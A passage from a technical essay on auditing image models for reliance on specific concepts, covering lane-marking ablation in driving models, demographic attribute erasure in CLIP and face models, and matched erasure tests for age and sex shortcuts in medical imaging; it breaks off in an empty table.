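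This is weak evidence that the model relies on road information. Tao and colleagues found the scene and the block through an exploratory search, and their change was about 2.5 times as large as the original activations. A change that large might have altered the plan regardless of what the block represented. The block covered roads and roadside structures, not lane markings specifically.

None of these studies trains a probe for lane markings, removes the probe's direction and measures the effect on steering. No other published study appears to do this either.

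### An illustrative audit

An auditor could run that test as in the following example, whose results are all invented. The model takes images from a front camera and outputs a steering angle.

#### Presence and position

The audit needs two concepts. *Markings present* is a yes-or-no property of the scene. *Position relative to the markings*, m, is the car's distance in metres to the right of the centre of its painted lane. A related quantity, e, is the same distance measured from where the lane's centre should be, judged from the road edges. On an ordinary road, m and e are nearly equal.

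Presence and position can affect steering in different ways. Suppose the model follows the markings when it detects them and the road edges when it doesn't:

s = −k[pm + (1 − p)e],

where s is the steering angle, with positive values to the right, k is a positive constant, and p is 1 if markings are present and 0 if not. Ablating presence by holding p at 0.5 gives s = −k(m + e)/2. On a marked road where m = e, this is the same steering angle as before. The auditor would find no effect, even though the model was following the markings.

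The effect appears when the lane markings and road edges conflict. If m = 0.4 and e = 0, ablating presence halves the steering correction, from −0.4k to −0.2k. The auditor should therefore ablate presence and position separately, then together, and include scenes where the two cues conflict.

#### Scenes where paint and road edge disagree

These scenes are also necessary for ablating position correctly. Suppose a layer stores the two distances as h = (m, e), both with an average of zero and the same spread, and their correlation is r. LEACE, which removes a concept's linear signal with the smallest average change, turns this activation into

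h′ = (0, e − rm).

Erasing m with LEACE also removes part of e, because m partly predicts e. If the auditor fits LEACE to ordinary roads, where m and e have a correlation of r = 0.95, a model that steers only by the road edges will change its output from −ke to −k(e − 0.95m). Where m = e, only 5% of the steering correction remains. The auditor could wrongly conclude that the model relied on lane markings, because erasing the lane's geometry also erased the road's. If m and e are uncorrelated, LEACE leaves e intact.

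In a simulator, the auditor can paint markings away from their usual position. The auditor should choose m and e independently and then place the paint to match, because shifting the paint at random leaves m and e correlated. If the painted lane lies o metres to the right of its usual position, then m = e − o. Even if o is independent of e and varies just as much, the correlation between m and e is 0.71. If m and e are chosen independently and both range from −0.5 to 0.5 metres, the paint may have to move by up to a metre, so the simulated roads need wide shoulders.

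Other cues also need to be varied independently of the markings. Vehicles ahead usually drive within the markings, so the auditor should leave them out of some scenes and vary their position relative to the markings in others. Bends are more difficult because the markings and the road edge curve together. The audit can test reliance on the car's sideways position, but it can't test reliance on the shape of the lane unless the simulator includes markings that bend differently from the road.

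For the presence probe, the auditor renders each scene with and without lane paint, on roads with and without a clear edge, and uses different roads for training and testing. The auditor also needs to test the probes on real images, because simulated roads have simpler textures. In the study by Theodoridis and colleagues, probes trained on CARLA images detected nearby pedestrians in real nuScenes images with 82–98% accuracy, but this doesn't guarantee that probes for paint will also work on real images. Photographs of the same road before and after resurfacing would provide a suitable test.

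#### Probing and ablating

The auditor trains a logistic probe for the presence of lane markings and a regression probe for m, separately for the left and right parts of the image. Both types of probe read from the residual stream between the vision layers and the layers that plan the steering. The auditor then fits LEACE to each region's activations and applies it to all tokens at the same point in the network.

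Some driving models use several images at once. The driving policy in *openpilot 0.11*, for example, uses two seconds of context at five frames per second. If a model keeps activations from earlier frames, erasing the markings only from the newest frame leaves them in the others. The auditor should start the ablation early enough to replace all the stored activations, and apply it to every camera that shows the road.

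After the ablation, new probes should still be able to decode e but not m. If they can decode neither, the ablation has removed road geometry as well. The auditor uses random directions of similar variance and shuffled values of m as nulls.

#### Steering frame by frame

In the scenes where m and e vary independently, the auditor can estimate how strongly the steering responds to each by fitting

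s = −(am + be) + c.

Here a is the steering correction in degrees for each metre from the centre of the painted lane, b is the same for the centre implied by the road edges, and c is a constant. The results might look like this:

| Condition | Response to paint, a | Response to road edge, b |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Position relative to markings erased | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Random directions erased | 2.9 | 1.0 |

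The first row shows that the steering depends on the paint, because only the images have changed. The ablation also shows that the model carries this information through the tested layer in a form that LEACE can remove. If *a* stayed at 3.0 after the ablation, the auditor would know from the image test that the ablation had missed something. Without that test, the auditor could mistake the same result for evidence that the model didn't use markings.

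Past motion has to be the same in all the scenes compared, as in the experiments by Gagvani and colleagues, because the model could otherwise infer the lane's path from a recorded turn. The auditor should also check the fit for different ranges of m, because a model may ignore small distances and react sharply near a line.

These are all frozen readouts. The auditor can add a retrained readout to find out whether a new steering layer could steer using other cues.

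#### Editing real recordings

As a cross-check on real roads, the auditor uses inpainting to remove the lane markings from recorded images and measures how the model's steering changes. For comparison, the auditor makes a second version with the same area of road redrawn but the markings put back. If the model steers differently on the two versions, the missing markings are a more likely cause than a change in the asphalt.

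Editing the lane markings out of an image removes both their presence and their position, so the effect should be compared with the effect of ablating both. If the edit changes the steering but the ablation doesn't, the information may have survived the ablation in nonlinear form or reached the output by another route. If the ablation changes the steering but the edit doesn't, the erased directions probably contained more than lane markings. An imperfect edit can also leave faint lines that the model still detects, so a person should check a sample of the edited images.

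#### Simulated drives

At 25 metres per second, a car pointing one degree off the lane's direction drifts sideways at 0.44 metres per second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so it crosses the line in about two seconds unless the model corrects the error. Simulated drives with the ablation applied at every step show whether the model makes that correction.

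The drives should cover roads with correctly placed markings, roads with markings shifted sideways, and roads with no markings. Each drive runs with and without ablation, using the same starting point and random noise. On unmarked roads, erasing the car's position relative to the markings should have little effect. If the car leaves these roads more often after the ablation, the cause is probably general damage to the model.

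On roads with shifted markings, the auditor has to count crossings of the painted line separately from departures from the road. A model that follows the road edges may cross the paint and still drive safely. The car's average position is also informative. On a straight road where the painted lane is shifted by o metres, the fitted steering formula with c = 0 predicts that the car will settle where

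a(e − o) + be = 0, so e = ao/(a + b).

With a = 3, b = 1 and a shift of 0.5 metres, the car should settle 0.38 metres from the centre implied by the road edges. After the ablation, with a = 0.2, the distance should be 0.08 metres. If the simulated car settles at these distances, the drives support the results from single images.

Detecting rare failures takes many drives. If a car never leaves its lane in 100 independent drives, the true departure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The auditor therefore needs enough drives to detect the smallest increase in departures that would matter.

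The table shows how the auditor could interpret different combinations of results, assuming that the effects of random and shuffled directions are small.

| Unaltered steering responds to paint position | Steering after position is erased | Simulated drives after position is erased | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Response to paint falls; response to road edge stays | More lane departures on marked roads, but not on unmarked roads | The model relies on markings and doesn't adequately replace them with other cues |
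| Yes | Response to paint falls; response to road edge stays | No meaningful increase in lane departures | The markings affect steering, but other cues keep the car in its lane on these roads |
| Yes | Response to paint stays | Any result | The ablation missed information that the model uses |
| No | No meaningful change | No meaningful change | Good evidence against reliance on marking position in the tested scenes, if new probes can no longer read it |
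| No | Response to road edge falls | More departures on marked and unmarked roads | No verdict on markings, because the ablation damaged road information |

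## Checking models of faces and people for reliance on demographic attributes

Some image models classify or rank pictures of people, for example by profession or by how well they match a search phrase. Fairness tests of such models usually compare error rates between groups. A reliance audit instead tests whether removing information about gender, age or skin colour from the activations changes the output.

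One common measure of unequal errors is the gap in true positive rates, which Saillenfest and Lemberger use:

gap = P(ŷ = y | woman, y) − P(ŷ = y | man, y),

where y is the correct label and ŷ is the model's prediction. For the label "doctor", this is the share of female doctors the model recognises minus the share of male doctors it recognises.

The gap can be large even if the model doesn't use gender. Suppose a classifier recognises doctors only by their stethoscopes, and 80% of the male doctors in the test photographs wear one but only 60% of the female doctors do. The gap is −20 percentage points, although the classifier gives a man and a woman with the same stethoscope the same score.

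The gap in recognition rates can also be zero because the model uses gender. Suppose photographs of female doctors tend to show fewer medical objects, and the classifier has learned to require fewer of them to classify a woman as a doctor. It may then recognise male and female doctors equally often, and erasing gender would create a gap.

The same applies to rankings. A search engine could show equal numbers of men and women in its top 100 results and still move individual pictures up or down because of gender. The auditor should therefore compare each picture's position before and after the ablation.

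### A proxy for gender: hair length

As in the example with lane markings and road edges, erasing gender also removes part of whatever correlates with it. Suppose a layer's activation is h = (l, g), where l is 1 for long hair and −1 for short hair, and g is 1 for women and −1 for men. There are equal numbers of men and women. Long hair is found in 80% of the women and 20% of the men, so the correlation between l and g is 0.6. Erasing gender with LEACE gives

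h′ = (l − 0.6g, 0).

The table compares two classifiers. One uses only hair and gives a score of l, while the other uses only gender and gives a score of 0.6g.

| Person | Hair classifier, before → after | Gender classifier, before → after | Change in either score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, long hair | 1 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0 | −0.6 |
| Woman, short hair | −1 → −1.6 | 0.6 → 0 | −0.6 |
| Man, long hair | 1 → 1.6 | −0.6 → 0 | +0.6 |
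| Man, short hair | −1 → −0.4 | −0.6 → 0 | +0.6 |

Erasing gender changes each person's score by the same amount in both classifiers. An auditor who looks only at these changes can't tell whether the model used gender or hair length.

To tell whether a classifier relies on gender or hair length, the auditor also needs to label hair length. Before any erasure, the hair classifier gives men and women with long hair the same score, while the gender classifier gives them different ones. The auditor can also erase only the gender difference that remains among people with the same hair length, which in this example gives h′ = (l, 0.6l). The hair classifier's scores then stay the same, while the gender classifier's scores change from 0.6g to 0.36l. But these tests separate gender only from the proxies the auditor has labelled, and makeup, jewellery or clothing could also be proxies.

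The distinction matters more for repairing the model than for the people it affects, because before erasure both classifiers score women 1.2 points higher than men on average.

### Conditional attribute leakage

Erasing gender made the hair classifier's scores depend on gender in a new way. Among people with long hair, women now score 0.4 and men 1.6. He and colleagues study this problem as *conditional attribute leakage*, in which activations reveal an attribute (here, gender) among people with the same task label (here, hair length).

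They distinguish this leakage from *imputation*, which means guessing the attribute from the task label alone. Anyone who knows that a person in the example has long hair can guess "woman" and be right 80% of the time, without seeing the activations. The best AUROC from such guesses is

½ + |β|/2,

where β is the share of one group with the task label minus the share of the other. In the example, β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the limit is 0.8.

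To measure leakage beyond imputation, He and colleagues compare only people with the same task label:

AUC_cond = v₀AUC₀ + v₁AUC₁.

AUC₀ and AUC₁ are the AUROCs for predicting the attribute among people without and with the task label. To get the weights, consider all pairs of people who have the same label but come from different attribute groups; v₀ is the proportion of these pairs without the label, and v₁ is the proportion with it. A conditional AUROC of 0.5 means the probe found nothing about the attribute beyond what the label reveals. In the example, men score higher than women at each hair length after the erasure, so a probe that also receives hair length can reach a conditional AUROC of 1.

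Linear erasure makes every linear score have the same average for men and women. A useful score for hair length is higher for long hair, which more women have, so the averages can be equal only if the score differs between men and women with the same hair length. If the score rises by d from short to long hair in both groups, women must score βd lower than men with the same hair, where β is the share of women with long hair minus the share of men with long hair. In the example, β is 0.6 and d is 2, so the gap is 1.2, the difference between 0.4 and 1.6.

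He and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the task and the attribute are associated, any method that hides the attribute from linear classifiers, both overall and within each task label, also removes the linear signal for the task.

#### Results on face attributes

He et al. tested this on CelebA, which contains 202,599 portraits of 10,177 people, with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They made 85 pairs of a task attribute and an attribute to hide, such as smiling and high cheekbones. For each pair, they used LEACE to erase the second attribute from the activations of four encoders, then trained new probes on portraits of other people. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the encoders.

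| Test after LEACE | AUROC for the erased attribute |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, images used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
| Linear probe, new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, new people | 0.863–0.903 |
| Better of the two, new people with the same task label | 0.860–0.900 |

LEACE left more than 90% of the conditional leakage in every encoder. However, most of this leakage is nonlinear, which LEACE is not designed to remove. On CLIP's activations, a linear probe that also received the task label reached a conditional AUROC of only 0.579. This rose to 0.619 for the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations, as the theory predicts.

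For most pairs, measuring leakage within task labels made little difference. The overall and conditional AUROCs differed by 0.003 on average. Few pairs had gender or age as the attribute to hide, so the experiment mainly tests the method.

#### When erasure misses the leak or makes it worse

The difference was larger on chest X-rays, where He and colleagues used an attribute much more strongly associated with the label. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without, so imputation alone could reach an AUROC of 0.886.

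After LEACE, the probes still detected the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, so the activations contained information beyond the diagnosis. An auditor could miss this by looking only at the best probe without access to the diagnosis, because its AUROC of 0.804 is below the imputation limit.

Another method, *orthogonalization*, made the leak worse. It predicts each activation from the attribute and subtracts the predicted part. In RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, it raised a neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. The average difference between patients with and without a tube includes many signs of a collapsed lung, so subtracting it according to each patient's tube status can add a new trace of the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

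Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), a variant proposed by He and colleagues, makes the attribute groups' average activations equal within each task label. It applies the same transformation to every image, so it doesn't need task labels for new ones. On the X-rays, it preserved more of the information needed for diagnosis than LEACE did. A linear probe detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.907 before erasure, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. Conditional leakage was almost the same for both methods. On CelebA, TC-LEACE helped only with strongly associated pairs, and its average advantage over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

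Given these results, the refit check in a reliance audit should also test for the attribute within each task label. For example, after an auditor erases gender from a profession classifier, new probes should fail to detect gender within the images of doctors and within the images of nurses, as well as across all the images.

### Attention heads linked to gender and age in CLIP

An auditor can ablate parts of the network instead of directions. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) did this with CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*. They used 25,416 photographs of people in 42 professions from FACET, a benchmark with labels for gender and age. CLIP predicted the person's profession correctly for 64.3% of the photographs by comparing each image with text.

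Each attention step in a transformer consists of several *heads* that work in parallel. This encoder has 24 layers of 16 heads, 384 in total. Each head adds its own vector to the class token, so the researchers could separate the heads' contributions and compare each one with text. They proceeded as follows:

1. They represented each profession and demographic group by the average of CLIP's activations for five phrases, such as "Woman" and "Female person". This replaced the usual probe trained on labelled images.
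2. For each head and profession, they averaged the head's contribution over all images of that profession. They then measured its cosine similarity to the profession and to each demographic group.
3. They selected heads that were clearly more similar to one demographic group than to the others, as long as they also had some similarity to the profession.
4. They ablated the selected heads by replacing each one's contribution with its average over all images.

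As a measure of bias, they compared the predicted professions of men and women who had the same true profession. For two groups, the measure is

V = √(χ²/N),

where N is the number of images and χ² measures how far the two groups' predictions differ from a common distribution. V is zero if the predictions have the same distribution in both groups. The table gives accuracy over all 42 professions and the researchers' overall figure for V.

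| Attribute | Heads ablated | Accuracy, % | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | None | 64.30 | 0.381 |
| Gender | Four selected heads | 64.72 | 0.362 |
| Gender | Four random heads from the same layers | 64.16 | 0.381 |
| Age | None | 64.30 | 0.224 |
| Age | Three selected heads | 64.50 | 0.222 |
| Age | Three random heads from the same layers | 63.87 | 0.226 |

The overall effect for gender was small, but the effect on doctors was large. Before the ablation, CLIP recognised 37.2% of male doctors and 13.4% of female doctors, and it classified 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses. Ablating the four heads raised the share of female doctors it recognised to 29.6% and lowered the share it classified as nurses to 55.3%. The results for men changed by less than three percentage points. A single head in the last layer accounted for 87% of the reduction in V for doctors.

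The test is partly circular because Yasser and colleagues chose their selection thresholds on the same images they tested on. They tried 2,400 combinations and kept the one that gave the lowest V without lowering accuracy, whereas the random heads were not chosen this way. Still, selection alone probably doesn't explain the result. V had a standard deviation of 0.002 across random sets, so if the effects were normally distributed, the best of 2,400 random sets would lower V by only about 0.007, compared with 0.019 for the selected heads. Choosing the thresholds on half of the images and testing on the other half would settle whether selection explains the result.

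The ablation also removed everything else these heads contributed, such as any information about clothing. The results are therefore good evidence that the heads contribute to the gap between male and female doctors, but weaker evidence that they do so through gender itself.

#### Why the age result was weaker

Ablating the age heads hardly changed V and didn't reduce the largest age difference, which was for guards. Before the ablation, CLIP recognised 89.3% of young guards but only 44.8% of older ones. Afterwards, it still recognised 44.8% of older guards, and V for guards rose slightly, from 0.238 to 0.247.

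Yasser and colleagues suggest that information about age may be spread over many heads, or that their text-based method may be poor at finding it. The phrases could be part of the problem, since "Adult", one of the phrases for middle age, also describes older people. Also, only seven professions showed significant age differences, compared with 19 for gender, and there were only 29 older guards. The researchers tested heads only in the last four layers, so the result doesn't show that CLIP makes little use of age.

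One head appeared in both lists. Ablating it reduced the gender difference for doctors but increased the age difference for guards. Auditors who ablate one attribute should therefore check the effects on other attributes.

### What a demographic label records

A probe learns to predict its labels, which may record how people describe themselves or how annotators perceive them in a picture. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), for example, uses "perceived gender" in its fairness tests on CelebA and FACET, with male and female as the only categories.

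Labels of perceived gender work for testing whether a model responds to a feminine or masculine appearance, because an image shows only how a person looks. Self-reported gender is better for testing whether a model makes more mistakes for people who identify as women.

A label's name can also be misleading. One of the text datasets that Saillenfest and Lemberger used has a label called "race" that records whether a tweet is in African-American or Standard American English.

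Coding gender as male or female also excludes some people. FACET has a non-binary category, but it covered only 55 of the images in the CLIP audit, and no more than ten in any profession. Yasser and colleagues required at least 20 images per group, so their statistical tests give no result for non-binary people.

#### Random and systematic errors

Random label errors do limited harm because they shrink the difference of means without changing its direction, so with enough images, LEACE removes the same information as it would with correct labels. But the probe will seem less accurate than it is. If it is right for 95% of people and 10% of the labels are wrong at random, it will agree with the labels only 86% of the time.

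Systematic labeling errors can change what the audit measures. In the hair example, suppose the annotators label everyone with long hair as a woman and everyone with short hair as a man. Only 20% of the labels are wrong, but the "gender" probe now detects hair length. Erasing the concept defined by these labels gives h′ = (0, g − 0.6l), and every score from the hair classifier becomes zero. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied entirely on gender. To detect such errors, the auditor can compare the annotators' labels with self-reports for some of the people and check whether the disagreements depend on hair, clothing or age.

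#### The EU rule on sensitive data

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, the current rule on using sensitive data to detect bias, to the EU's AI Act. The article allows suppliers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of personal data, as an exception, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. The supplier must limit reuse of the data, secure it, restrict and document access, and record why it was needed. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The article extends this permission to suppliers and users of other AI systems and to users of high-risk systems, if the bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, but it doesn't oblige them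 to look for bias. The special categories include racial or ethnic origin and health data but not sex or age, according to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page, so ordinary data protection rules apply to those two. The article also forbids giving other parties access to the data, which could make it hard for a company to share it with an outside auditor.

### Erasure as a fairness remedy

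If a model relies on gender, erasing gender may make it fairer. Some experiments show smaller differences between groups after gender is erased. Saillenfest and Lemberger used their nonlinear method, LEOPARD, to erase gender from a language model's activations for biographies, then trained new classifiers to predict professions.

| Dimensions kept | Accuracy, % | Typical gap in true positive rates, percentage points |
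|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 79.5 | 15.6 |
| 250 | 70.1 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 8.2 |

With 250 dimensions, the correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each profession also fell, from 0.84 to 0.13. But accuracy fell by nine points, and a classifier can narrow the gap by doing worse for the group it used to recognise more often.

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) describes training classifiers on CLIP's features while discouraging them from revealing gender. This reduced bias amplification (how much a model exaggerates gender patterns in its training data) by about 1.5 percentage points and slightly lowered performance, which was a better trade-off than deleting gender-biased concepts altogether.

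A more basic difficulty is that definitions of fairness can conflict. *Demographic parity* requires a model to assign each label to the same share of each group. *Equalized odds* requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. In the hair example, a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors in either group. But it assigns "long hair" to 80% of women and 20% of men, which violates demographic parity, and a classifier could satisfy demographic parity here only by making mistakes.

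As He et al. point out, LEACE enforces a linear version of demographic parity, while TC-LEACE enforces a linear version of equalized odds. Erasing an attribute with LEACE can therefore harm people whose label is typical of their group. In the hair example, LEACE reduces the score difference between a long-haired woman and a short-haired man from 2 to 0.8.

A similar effect occurred on the chest X-rays. A linear probe ranked a patient with both a collapsed lung and a tube above a patient with neither about 95% of the time before erasure, and 61% of the time after LEACE. A neural network lost much less accuracy overall, so the loss depends on which classifier uses the activations.

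Reducing errors for one group can also create errors elsewhere. In the CLIP audit, ablating the gender heads made the model 7.6 points more accurate for doctors but 5.4 points less accurate for nurses. Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend ablation for diagnosing bias but not for correcting it. Erasure can widen a gap if the model was using gender to compensate for weaker evidence, as in the example of female doctors photographed with fewer medical objects. Developers who use erasure as a remedy need to measure the finished system's errors on new images for each group and each label.

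## Checking medical image models for reliance on age, sex and race

Researchers first showed that networks can recognise a patient's age, sex and race in medical images. They then developed tests of whether the networks' diagnoses depend on these attributes.

### Recognising race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to recognise self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. On chest X-rays, the networks recognised Asian, Black and White patients with AUROCs of 0.91–0.99, even when tested on images from a different collection than the training images.

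The researchers could not find out how the networks predicted race. Classifiers given only the patient's age, sex, diagnoses and body build predicted it with an AUROC of about 0.65. In most cases, a ninth of the image was almost as informative as the whole. The networks also predicted race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

The researchers trained these networks to recognise race, so the results show that the images contain information about race, not that a diagnostic model uses it. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish new differences in performance between racial groups. The finding also may not hold for every type of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of ultrasound videos of the heart, networks recognised age and sex accurately but did worse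 on race, especially at other institutions. Their race predictions seemed to come from known confounders.

### Encoding without proof of use

Glocker and colleagues took networks trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to recognise race. The new layer reached AUROCs of 0.77–0.80 whether the rest of the network had learned from X-rays of all patients, X-rays of White patients only, or everyday photographs. When the rest of the network had random weights, the layer still reached 0.67–0.75. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything about race from being trained for diagnosis.

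They also tested whether unequal error rates came from the model or from the test images. In CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, they set the threshold so that the model wrongly reported "no finding" for 20% of the patients who had a finding. The rate for Black patients was 23%, but it fell to 20% when they resampled the test images to balance race, age and the frequency of disease. The model still detected fluid around the lungs less often in Black patients who had it (72%) than in White patients who had it (78%).

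Finally, Glocker and colleagues plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. Healthy patients tended to lie apart from ill ones, and younger patients lay closer to the healthy ones, but patients did not obviously separate by sex or race. They found no strong evidence that the models used race, although they warn that a visual check can miss weak effects. They did not remove race from the activations, so they could not measure how much the diagnoses depended on it.

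### Training with more or less age information

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how much a network learns about age. They added a second output that predicts the patient's age, and scaled its influence on the layers it shares with the diagnosis output. A positive scale pushes these layers to represent age more clearly, and a negative one less clearly. They trained 125 networks for each test, using five random seeds at each of 25 scales. If the networks that encode age more strongly are also less fair, age is probably acting as a shortcut.

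Their measure of unfairness was how quickly the odds of a positive result change with age among patients with the same diagnosis. For fluid around the lungs, they ran the test on three versions of the training data:

| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without fluid | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 3 years | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
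| Balanced | About zero | Not significant |

The comparison also shows that how well a network encodes age is, by itself, little guide to how much it relies on age. Among networks that could predict age to within 8.5–9.5 years, the odds of a positive result changed by about 47% per decade of age in those trained on the biased data and by 1.6% in those trained on the balanced data.

In a test for enlarged hearts, stronger encoding of race went with greater unfairness (correlation 0.47). In a model of skin conditions, the researchers found unequal performance for acne but no significant correlation with age encoding (0.18), although patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The correlation for fluid around the lungs was only slightly stronger (0.22), so the two results are closer than the researchers' different conclusions suggest.

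Brown and colleagues state that their method detects shortcuts but does not measure their strength. The method also requires training many new networks, so it tests a training procedure rather than a single finished model.

### Shortcut or shared biology

Erasing age from a model's activations often makes its diagnoses less accurate. One possible explanation is that the model used age as a shortcut. For example, glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, is more common in older people, so a classifier may have learned to treat an old-looking retina as a sign of the disease. It would then produce false alarms for healthy older patients.

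The other explanation is that glaucoma and ageing change the image in similar ways, since both alter the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. According to *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images unveils sex-specific clinical and genetic signatures*, networks that estimate age from retinal photographs use the optic disc as well as the blood vessels and the macula. Erasing age could therefore also remove real signs of glaucoma.

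An invented example shows how the two explanations can produce the same loss. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates: x, how old the retina looks in years, and z, another sign of glaucoma. z averages 10 points higher in patients with glaucoma than in those without, and both coordinates have a standard deviation of 10 within each group. In the shortcut case, x equals the patient's real age, and patients with glaucoma average 10 years older. In the shared-biology case, both groups have the same ages, but glaucoma makes the retina look 10 years older.

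In both cases, the best classifier adds the two coordinates and has an AUROC of 0.84. After the auditor erases x and retrains the classifier, the AUROC is 0.76. The cases differ only once the auditor compares patients of the same age:

| Case | All patients, before → after erasing x | Patients of the same age, before → after erasing x |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.84 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.76 |
| Shared biology | 0.84 → 0.76 | 0.84 → 0.76 |

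In the shortcut case, x no longer predicts glaucoma among patients of the same age, so using x does not help a classifier trained on them. If glaucoma itself changes x, erasing x still lowers the classifier's performance.

### The matched erasure test

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, turned this idea into a test, which uses "overlap" for shared biology. It works as follows:

1. Average each image's patch tokens at a layer two-thirds of the way through a pretrained encoder. Fit a logistic regression to predict the disease, and measure its AUROC on patients it was not trained on.
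2. Compute two differences of means, one between the sexes and one between patients aged 60 or over and younger patients. Make the two directions perpendicular, project both out of the activations, and retrain the classifier. The loss L is the AUROC before erasure minus the AUROC after it.
3. As a null, give each patient the age and sex of another patient chosen at random, and repeat step 2 with the directions this produces.
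4. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age is within two years. Repeat the erasure, retraining and null on these pairs alone.
5. Subtract the average loss from 20 shuffles on the matched patients to get the excess loss: E = L − (1/20) Σₖ Lₖ.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with 20 different random pairings, because a single pairing could be lucky.

Sharma counts a result as overlap if the average excess loss is at least 0.001 and at least 18 of the 20 pairings show an excess loss. Comparison with the null prevented a false alarm at an early layer of one X-ray encoder, where erasing age and sex from matched patients produced a loss of 0.023, but erasing shuffled demographics produced a loss of 0.024.

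#### Twelve settings

The audit covered two collections of retinal photographs and one of chest X-rays. ODIR-5K has 6,713 photographs, including 316 of eyes with glaucoma. PAPILA has 420, including 87 with glaucoma, and its healthy volunteers are younger than its patients. Sharma used the NIH's public chest X-rays to study 1,496 patients with an enlarged heart and 3,033 with fluid around the lungs, and compared each group with 8,000 patients without findings. Patients with either condition were on average about five years older than those without findings.

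The encoders RETFound and Dual-IFM were trained on retinal photographs, RAD-DINO on chest X-rays, and DINOv2, which comes in several sizes, on everyday photographs. A negative number in the table means that erasing age and sex did less harm than erasing shuffled demographics.

| Task | Encoder | Loss, all patients | Excess loss, matched on age | Excess loss, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
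| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | RETFound | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.0003 |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | DINOv2 | 0.008 | −0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | Dual-IFM | 0.021 | 0.003 | −0.0005 |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | RETFound | 0.057 | −0.017 | Not run |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | DINOv2 | 0.090 | −0.003 | Not run |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | Dual-IFM | 0.032 | −0.010 | Not run |
| Enlarged heart | RAD-DINO | 0.016 | 0.002 | −0.0005 |
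| Enlarged heart | DINOv2-B | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.0000 |
| Enlarged heart | DINOv2-L | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| Fluid around the lungs | RAD-DINO | 0.013 | 0.000 | −0.0004 |
| Fluid around the lungs | DINOv2-B | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.0004 |
| Fluid around the lungs | DINOv2-L | 0.016 | 0.000 | −0.0003 |

Erasing age and sex lowered the AUROC in all 12 settings, and by more than erasing shuffled demographics did. From this result alone, an auditor would have reported reliance in every setting without knowing whether it was a problem.

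The largest losses, on PAPILA, disappeared after matching on age. The classifiers still recognised glaucoma in the matched eyes with AUROCs of 0.72–0.80, whereas age and sex alone did no better than chance. However, Sharma could match only 79 pairs, so the results are very uncertain. At an earlier layer of DINOv2, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the matched result ran from a loss of 0.033 to a gain of 0.029.

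Matching on age alone left a consistent excess loss in all three enlarged-heart settings and in RETFound on ODIR-5K, which would have looked like shared biology. Also matching on sex removed the excess loss while keeping nearly all the pairs, so the classifiers had apparently been using sex as a shortcut. Auditors therefore need to match on every attribute they erase.

Sharma concludes that a demographic shortcut best explains all 12 losses. But under the test's rule, an excess loss in 11 to 17 of the 20 pairings is inconclusive, and two of the results fall in that range after matching on age and sex. DINOv2-L had an excess loss in 12 pairings for enlarged hearts, and DINOv2-B in 17 for fluid around the lungs. The excess losses averaged only 0.0002 and 0.0004, respectively.

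Cataracts are a useful comparison because they are strongly related to age. On ODIR-5K, age and sex alone predicted them with an AUROC of 0.725. Erasing both lowered the classifiers' AUROC by 0.010–0.012 on all eyes and by almost nothing on matched eyes, where it was still about 0.96. Sharma calls this a disease without a shortcut. By the test's rule, a significant loss that disappears after matching would count as a small shortcut, but clearly very little of the classifiers' accuracy depends on age.

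#### Tests with planted answers

A test that never finds shared biology is convincing only if it could have found some, so Sharma also built cases with known answers.

In the first check, Sharma added an age shortcut by keeping all 316 glaucoma eyes from ODIR-5K and choosing younger healthy eyes for comparison, which widened the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. RETFound's loss on all patients rose from 0.030 to 0.058, but its excess loss after matching on age hardly changed, from 0.006 to 0.005, so matching had removed the added confounding as intended.

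The second check added biology shared by disease and aging. It shifted the activations of diseased patients along the age direction, so that the classifier represented them as older. The table shows the results after matching on age and sex, with the shift measured in standard deviations.

| Activations | Shift | Loss, all patients | Excess loss, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
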